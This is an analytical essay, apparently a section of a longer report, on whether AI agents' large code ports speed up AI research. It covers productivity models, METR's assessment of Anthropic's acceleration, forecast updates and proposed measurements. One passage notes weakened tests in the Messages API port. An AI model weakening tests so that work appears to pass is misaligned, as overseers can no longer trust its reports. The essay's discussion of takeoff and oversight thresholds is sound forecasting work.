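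When migrations make up a small share of AI research work, the exact speedup on them hardly matters. Google's experts found that agents made porting its production models about six to eight times faster. If migrations were 10% of the work, raising that speedup from 6 to 20 times would add only about one percentage point to the overall gain. Forecasters would therefore learn more from a good estimate of the share than from a better estimate of how much Bun's port saved.

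The share also has to be measured from before AI sped up the work. If a researcher used to spend half the week on ports and now does them 20 times faster, ports take up only about 5% of the time needed for the same week's work. Anyone who surveyed researchers today could easily conclude that ports had never taken much time.

### What eight times as much code implies

The bottleneck formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever becomes easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

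In July 2026, Kwa estimated how much more research the extra code might represent, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions. He started with the Cobb-Douglas model, which economists often use when producing something takes more than one input. Here the inputs are code, *C*, and all other research work, *W*:

output = C^β × W^(1−β),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output per researcher rises by 8^β. With half of research time spent coding, that is

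8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

For a researcher who spent half the time coding and now codes eight times faster, the bottleneck formula would give a speedup of only 1.78. This is lower than the Cobb-Douglas figure because the bottleneck formula requires a fixed amount of other work for every line of code, while Cobb-Douglas allows some of that work to be replaced by more coding. For example, a researcher might implement eight versions of an experiment instead of spending a day working out which one is most promising.

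Nobody knows how well code can replace other research work, so Kwa also used a more general model with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It has an extra parameter, *σ*, which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. If AI makes researchers *g* times faster at coding, and they divide their time in the best way, output per researcher rises by a factor of

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)).

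Setting *σ* to 0 turns this into the bottleneck formula, and as *σ* approaches 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. The eightfold rise in code then limits which combinations of *g* and *σ* are possible:

| *σ* | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much code. They need a much smaller speedup if code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of their time on it. The effects cancel this closely only when code output has grown about seven- or eightfold, so the method would be less reliable for a company whose code output had grown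 50-fold.

A strict bottleneck can't explain the eightfold rise in code. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their research, and therefore their code. Either the extra code replaced some other work, or much of it contributed little to research.

### Why more code may not mean equal value

Ports are an example of code that adds less than its length suggests. The Bun port added about a million lines of Rust in the quarter Anthropic measured, and afterwards Bun did much the same things as before. It is unclear whether Anthropic's count includes Bun, but any company that ports its software will look more productive by this measure.

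Kwa adjusts for such problems in several ways. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Combined with the adjustment for low-stakes code, this lowers his estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08.

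Researchers may also use AI to write code that is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, and build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. They would not have written the code for either by hand.

The weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Some may instead generate code because it is fun. In METR's trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower, although the tools have improved greatly since then. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It excludes any help AI gives with work other than coding, so the true figure could also be higher.

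Researchers' own estimates are larger. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure when Anthropic first reported it in April. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that the company had published almost nothing about its survey and that "productivity" could mean very different things:

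- How much faster would everyone have to work, with no AI, to get as much done?
- How many times more employees would the company need, with no AI?
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?

The last question gives the highest numbers because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Sumner did in 11 days what he thought would take three engineers a year, which makes him nearly 70 times faster by this measure. But his team would never have attempted the port without agents, so the company did not get 70 times as much of its planned work done. Anthropic's March poll partly avoided this problem because it was about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

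Greenblatt cared most about the first question and guessed, with low confidence and from outside the company, that the answer was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. METR (2026) also found a staff survey unconvincing when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

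### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Doubling the speed of every researcher would not double the pace of AI progress, because research also needs computing power. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt models progress in AI algorithms as

labour speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

He thinks about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and a third from larger training runs. If researchers became four times faster, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole would be

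(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

If ports took up 10% of research time and became 20 times faster, the same model would give a 4% increase in the pace of AI progress. At a 50% share, the increase would be 28%. Greenblatt considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for labour, so these figures would be rough even if we knew the share.

### How cheap ports could help indirectly

The bottleneck formula counts only time that was already being spent, so it leaves out ports that nobody used to do. Agents have made some of these affordable, including the Bun and GitHub ports. If a company would not have paid $500,000 for a port done by hand but willingly pays $165,000 for agents to do it, the port is probably worth something in between. Such ports are useful, but valuing them at what they would have cost by hand would exaggerate their benefit.

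Anthropic describes a similar case in maintenance. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude nobody would have done it. Work like this makes a company's software more reliable, but only some of that software is for research.

Small ports could matter more to researchers than famous large ones, because testing someone else's idea often means rebuilding it inside the company's own training code. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) relays an Anthropic researcher's account that programming a single idea could take up to two days, so some experiments never happened, and that staff now test far more ideas with AI. A record of how researchers used to spend their time would miss this benefit because it would leave out the experiments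 they skipped.

Ports to other chips could have a larger effect because they add computing power. In Greenblatt's model, a port that gives a company 20% more computing power for experiments speeds up AI progress by about 6%, compared with 4% from the direct saving of labour at a 10% share. This assumes that the company can get the extra chips and run its software on them at a competitive speed, which public reports of such ports rarely show. A company that could have bought more of its usual chips for the same money would gain much less.

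Faster software can also free computing power that a company already has, as the switch to FlexAttention did in the NanoGPT speedrun. The savings matter most when they come from the chips that train and run models. Anthropic's Messages API has needed about 70% less processor time since its port to Rust, but that saving is on the ordinary processors that handle requests, which can't take over the work of GPUs. The company can buy GPUs with the money it saves, but that helps research much less than a 70% cut in GPU time would.

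Agents are getting better at finding such savings. When Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code left much more room for improvement than a company's training system or the heavily optimised NanoGPT program would.

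### Experiments and judgement as limits

Faster programming speeds up research only until researchers run short of something else, such as compute. A team might have enough GPUs for ten experiments a week but only enough engineers to program six. If programming became 20 times faster, the engineers could program 120 experiments a week, but the GPUs could still run only ten. After that, the team could progress faster only by choosing better experiments, reducing the compute each one needs, or getting more GPUs.

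Experiments are expensive even for small models like SmolLM3, and porting training software uses GPUs that could otherwise run them. Agents could write the code for a port for almost nothing, but most of the cost would remain because it comes from the training runs needed to test the port.

Human judgement is another limit. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Some of the review can be automated. Anthropic found that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, but the rest would have needed another check.

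Scientists in other fields already report similar bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check AI's output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academics followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests. Most of these scientists don't build AI, so the studies show where bottlenecks can appear but not how severe they are at an AI company.

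Judgement may also become less of a limit as models improve. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If Claude is a fair judge of other Claude models, this shows that their judgement is improving. It doesn't show that their judgement is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

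### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic measured the combined effect of these gains and limits. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

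The access was unusually deep and included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, though METR did not ask to try those models itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could read the recent gains as a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old trend. Adding the internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

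The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

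Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

After considering all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks agents do best in ports. Progress on open-ended research may be slower.

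METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

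Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for whether experiments and judgement will slow progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

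To double progress, researchers would have to become much more than twice as fast. Greenblatt's model puts the required speedup at a factor of about 5.3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it was four to nine at the start of the acceleration and is perhaps ten now, because each algorithmic improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff put their own speedup at a factor of 12 on average in informal Slack polls. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had voted with emoji.

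These figures are much higher than Kwa's 2.5 in July or Greenblatt's 1.55 in April. Models improved a lot in those months, but METR's estimate could also be too high, or the formulas that convert researchers' speed into AI progress could be wrong. Whatever the explanation, faster ports alone could not have produced the doubling. Even if ports had taken up 10% of research time, making them 20 times faster would make researchers only 1.10 times faster overall, and they would still need to have become 4.8 times faster in other ways.

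### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold under two conditions:

1. The company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

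In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the twofold threshold in July.

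In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its S-1 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The threshold includes expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could meet it without having measured a doubling.

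None of this evidence isolates the effect of migrations. Anthropic's code count includes every kind of code, its staff polls cover all kinds of work, and METR's main measurement tracks how good the finished models are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research and development AI performs. To estimate how much automating migrations speeds up research, they would also have to publish how many hours their researchers spent on migrations before agents, how many they spend now, and which of today's migrations they would have skipped without agents.

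## How far should successful ports move forecasts of timelines and takeoff?

The first large ports by agents were good evidence that AI research automation was closer than many forecasters had thought. Another port of the same kind should now hardly change a forecast. A success should change a forecast only in proportion to how surprising the success is, and agents have ported enough well-tested programs that one more would surprise few people. Ports are also much weaker evidence about takeoff than about timelines.

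### Greenblatt's update in odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change, however impressive the evidence looks.

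In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. His odds roughly doubled, from 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18 to 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35, so he treated what he had learned as about twice as likely if full automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. He also gave a 30% probability to AI research parity by the same date, but parity is an easier milestone, so comparing that 30% with the old 15% would exaggerate his update.

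Large software tasks were only one of his four main reasons:

- Several models in a row, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were better than he had expected.
- Agents completed checkable software tasks that would take people months to years. His examples included Carlini's C compiler and his own trials.
- He expected AI companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.
- Better scaffolds helped agents on very large tasks more than he had thought.

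He had also seen evidence against shorter timelines. The models had poor judgement in many domains, and it was improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. The doubling already took all of this into account.

Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the change came from large software tasks. If they accounted for half of a doubling, for example, their contribution would be a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, because likelihood ratios multiply.

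| Share of the update due to large software tasks | Likelihood ratio | 15% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.0 | 26% |
| Half | 1.41 | 20% |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 17% |

Large software tasks are one of four reasons for his update that he lists among the largest, so attributing between a quarter and a half of the update to them seems reasonable. That would be a shift of two to five percentage points. He warns that his numbers aren't stable, and he had moved somewhat towards longer timelines in the week before he published them.

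The size of Greenblatt's update also depends on what he expected before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much. Someone who already expected agents to complete year-long software tasks by early 2026 had little reason to update.

Greenblatt made most of his update in February 2026 and refined it in March, so it can't reflect the Bun port, which Sumner merged in May. But by then Greenblatt was already predicting much stronger performance on tasks of this kind. A forecaster who adopts his 26% and then treats the Bun port as a surprise would count much of the same evidence twice.

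### Why the tenth port is worth less than the first

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to full automation by the end of 2028 (all numbers here are invented). She thinks there is a 60% chance that the best current model is good at large ports if automation is coming that soon, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A model that is good at large ports completes nine out of ten, and one that isn't completes one out of ten.

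The model then completes its first large port. If automation is near, the chance of that success was

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

and if it isn't,

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The likelihood ratio is 0.58/0.34 ≈ 1.7, which raises her forecast from 20% to 30%. Later successes do much less:

| Successful ports, with no failures | Chance of full automation by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
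| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 33% |

After two successes she is almost certain that the model is good at ports. She then gives the third port an 89% chance of success if automation is near and 88% if it isn't, so a third success would barely change her forecast. Even an endless run of successes could only prove that the model is good at ports, which is twice as likely if automation is near as if it isn't. Successful ports alone can therefore never raise her forecast above 33%.

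If she instead treated the ten ports as independent and multiplied her odds by 1.7 for each one, she would reach 98%. Real forecasters can make a milder version of this mistake by counting Bun, Krieger's tool and the Messages API as three separate pieces of evidence. All three were ports by Claude models at Anthropic, so the evidence they provide mostly overlaps. A first success by an unrelated model would add slightly more evidence, but not much more, because AI companies use similar training methods.

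The Bun port gave little reason to expect that agents could move a full training system to new chips with matching loss curves and competitive speed, so a port of that kind could still be surprising. The forecaster would need new estimates of how probable that success was under fast and slow timelines, and the two might differ widely.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters do reason this way. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. Participants estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. Both groups thought that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, would give them little information, because many of them already expected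 such scores by 2027.

They were then asked to imagine agents that beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The specialists' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that harder, more open-ended tasks are more informative, at least to people who doubt that agents will succeed at them.

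### Did large ports come before the speedup?

Successful ports are a leading indicator only if they come before the acceleration they are meant to predict. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, so the best available test is to check whether the main ports came before then.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Faster progress at Anthropic begins, by METR's estimate |
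| Early 2026 | Agents write a C compiler and port a large game |
| April 2026 | Anthropic starts checking Claude's Rust version of the Messages API |
| 14 May 2026 | Sumner merges the Bun port |
| Mid-July 2026 | Anthropic's models may already have crossed its threshold for twofold acceleration |
| August 2026 | Bun's Rust version has its first stable release |
| September 2026 | Anthropic moves public API traffic to the Rust version |
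| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its assessment |

How far successful ports should move forecasts depends on which outcome is being forecast. The ports came too late to warn that progress was about to speed up, since Sumner merged the Bun port about seven months after the faster period began. But METR credits AI with most of the speedup only in the later months of that period. The Bun port may still have preceded a twofold acceleration caused mainly by AI, since METR was unsure even in mid-July whether Anthropic's models had crossed that threshold.

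The Bun port came almost six months before METR's assessment, so it gave people outside Anthropic early news of something the company could already see for itself. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Sumner, too, used a model that the public didn't yet have.

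This sequence rules out the idea that huge ports appeared long before AI began to speed up research. It can't show that ports predict anything, because better models probably caused both the ports and the speedup. It also covers only one company, and whether the ports look early or late depends on the start date chosen. METR measured how fast models improve, not how much research engineering AI has automated. Full automation hasn't happened, so nobody can yet measure how far ahead of it the ports came.

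Testing the indicator properly would require following several developers over several generations of models to see whether a model's skill at ports predicts how much engineering work AI does at that model's developer six months later. Skill at ports would also have to predict this better than a general measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, since nearly every score has been rising.

### How ports do on the four conditions

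On timing, then, ports have given outsiders some warning of AI-driven acceleration at one company, with an unknown amount of warning for full automation.

Ports and research engineering improve partly for the same reason. Companies train models on tasks that a computer can check, which helps with ports, debugging and much of the code that researchers need. But research also needs judgement, and Greenblatt suspects that outside the domains where companies do a lot of reinforcement learning, judgement improves mainly through pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. He guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If he is right, ports will improve faster than judgement, and forecasts extrapolated from ports will predict the automation of research engineering too early. TasteVal's results suggest that the difference is smaller than he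 feared, at least on problems with a clear score.

Ports are now a poor way to tell small advances from large ones. When agents can port most well-tested programs, another successful port no longer distinguishes one model from the next. Cost, human hours and regressions could still distinguish them, but published accounts of ports define all three differently. Kinniment and colleagues face a similar problem with METR's tasks. Ports of training systems and other software that is expensive to check would leave more room for improvement.

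Passing a test suite is too easy to fake, as the weakened tests in the Messages API port showed. It is much harder to fake a port that runs for months in a widely used program, as the Bun and Messages API ports eventually did. Even then, a reader who doesn't know which decisions the engineers made can't tell how much of the ability was the model's.

### What ports leave untested about takeoff

Forecasters can agree about when AI will automate research and still disagree about what happens next. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation until AI is superintelligent.

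Davidson describes the feedback loop in three steps:

1. Better models do more research work.
2. This raises the total amount of research effort.
3. More research effort produces better models.

The main question is whether each round of the loop yields more than the last when computing power stays fixed. Suppose the first round raises a model's score by 10 points and all rounds take equally long. If each round yields 80% as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 50 points. At 120%, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and progress accelerates until something else runs short.

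A successful port is evidence about part of the first step, since it shows that a better model can do more engineering. It is compatible with both 80% and 120%, because it leaves the other links untested:

- **From engineering to research effort.** Extra code helps only if researchers have enough computing power to run the experiments.
- **From research effort to better models.** Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A port copies a design that already exists, so it can't show how quickly this happens.
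- **From discoveries to a new model.** A developer has to train a new model before it can benefit from many improvements. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added these training runs to its forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Ports bear on takeoff in one indirect way, through the accelerating growth that Greenblatt sees in time horizons on easily checked tasks. He considers this a real example of accelerating growth in a moderately representative domain, and it started sooner than he expected. If the same happened in research, progress after parity would be faster. But a port gives an agent a correct answer to check against, and research usually doesn't, so it is unclear how far the trend will carry over.

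Subtracting one forecast date from another is also a bad way to estimate the length of takeoff. Greenblatt's median dates for parity and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The figures differ because each milestone has a small chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median further out. He also thinks early parity and fast takeoff tend to go together, so he would expect an even shorter gap if parity came in 2028. Evidence for shorter timelines can therefore be weak evidence for a faster takeoff, even when it doesn't test any link in the loop.

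### The case for a large update

The best argument for a large update is that forecasters were wrong about something important. Greenblatt's earlier estimate of the gap between agents' time horizons on easily checked tasks and on METR's tasks was about five times too low. An error of that size suggests that his picture of AI progress was too pessimistic in general. He also argues that very strong performance on easily checked tasks could speed up research directly. It would also mean that modest improvements in judgement might let agents do work that is harder to check.

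Later events supported the forecasters who shortened their timelines early. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, three months after the Bun port, the group reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues now estimate from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by that much by November.

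Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people are now making updates they should have made months ago. Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly describing their own acceleration, and he thinks people should have believed them without an outside report. The same criticism could apply to anyone who dismissed the large ports in spring.

But this argument looks stronger in hindsight than it is. Ports were one of several signs that pointed to the acceleration, so a forecaster could have predicted it from staff surveys or benchmark scores without paying attention to them.

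### The case for a small update

The case for a small update is that much of AI research is unlike porting code. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of AI research, and that it takes up less of researchers' time as AI automates it. He thinks automation of some long, messy tasks could lag behind that of software engineering by many years. If it does, research would still depend on people even if agents could port every program.

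A reader of Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* makes the related point that a junior developer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks doesn't automatically become as good as a senior one at planning and guiding a million-line project. The Bun port fits this well, since Sumner made the strategic decisions and the agents carried them out.

Todd himself doubted in spring that a feedback loop had begun. He thought Claude Mythos's apparent lead over the trend was more likely due to a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large training run. He also noted that one surprising model should barely change the estimate of a long trend. His doubts were sensible at the time, but METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and the faster progress has lasted a year. Wiblin's objection holds up better, because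 METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the need for judgement and expensive experiments will hold research back for long once AI can do the engineering easily. A port can't settle this, since it needs little of either. Someone who first learned of agent ports in early 2026 could reasonably have made an update as large as Greenblatt's. By December, a forecaster who already knows about Bun and the Messages API should barely update on another similar port.

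### Where forecasts stand now

The latest forecasts use different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | AI research parity | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 10% by the end of 2026 |
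| Cotra | As of April 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Greenblatt's and Cotra's figures predate METR's assessment and are probably out of date. In early 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that full automation was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026, but that she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out 2026. In November, she called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks a naive reading of it implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. If the acceleration compounds, a simple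 extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but she doesn't present this as her median.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast the most. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them expect one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development. Their methods still give considerably different dates. Extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The model gives a later date if they also assume that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May.

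None of these methods uses the size or success of ports. The August forecast helps to explain why. The AI Futures Project had previously relied on METR's time horizons, but it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because the target is easier to define. In its simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which gives

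5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months.

If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring, the same formula gives about 13 months. Uplift is hard to measure, but we know how an error in it would change the forecast. There is no such target for ports, so nobody knows whether agents that can port a million lines are one year or ten years away from automating research, and a port of ten million lines wouldn't tell us.

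### Measurements that would tell forecasters more

Ports would be better evidence if someone designed them as tests, starting by registering the tasks in advance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a certain kind of port if automation is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. One success on a task chosen beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. But if ten teams try and the public hears only that somebody succeeded, the chance of that news is 99.9% if automation is near and 89% if it isn't. The ratio for the same port then falls to about 1.1, which makes it much weaker evidence.

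A good test might therefore work like this:

1. An independent group picks 20 programs at random from a published list, before the agents start. It sets a budget and a definition of success for each.
2. It publishes every attempt, including those that the agents or their supervisors abandon.
3. Engineers log every intervention, with the time it took and the decision it changed.
4. Successful ports replace the old programs in live use, and the group counts regressions for several months.
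5. Some of the programs are expensive to check. For example, agents might port a training system with a budget for only three full-scale runs, so that they have to choose their tests carefully.

The last requirement matters most for forecasting AI research automation, because it tests judgement that ordinary ports don't require. It would also be the hardest to fund. The live trials would be slow, and the models might be two generations old by the end. The group could publish early results and correct them later.

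In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation directly. Several of them measure the same things as the improved port tests, but across all of a company's research:

| Improvement to port tests | Closest metric from Chan and colleagues | How feasible they consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks registered in advance | Scores on evaluations of AI research skills | High |
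| Ports with and without human help | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate |
| Human hours logged | Software that tracks how researchers spend their time | Moderate |
| Failures and later regressions reported | Share of AI-generated work with defects, and when people found them | Low to moderate |

Their trials compare people working alone, AI working alone, and both working together. The same design applied to ports would show how much a supervisor like Sumner contributes. If agents alone did as well as agents with an engineer, the port would be much stronger evidence of automation.

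Time tracking would give forecasters two numbers they lack: the share of research time spent on ports, and the share that has shifted from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift of this kind as strong evidence of automation. Time-tracking software might miss time that people spend thinking away from their screens, and employees may object to it on privacy grounds.

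Other metrics cover things that no port can show, including how much AI takes part in important decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, and what share of research spending goes to computing power instead of people. Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. For instance, the number of researchers could stay high or even rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they are still needed for the remaining work.

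These metrics would be better evidence than ports if companies published them, but some are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share the most sensitive ones confidentially with governments or auditors. Outsiders could run the port tests on open-source programs without a company's permission, though only with released models. Ideally, forecasters would have both, so they could check whether a model's results on registered ports predict how researchers at its developer spend their time a few months later.
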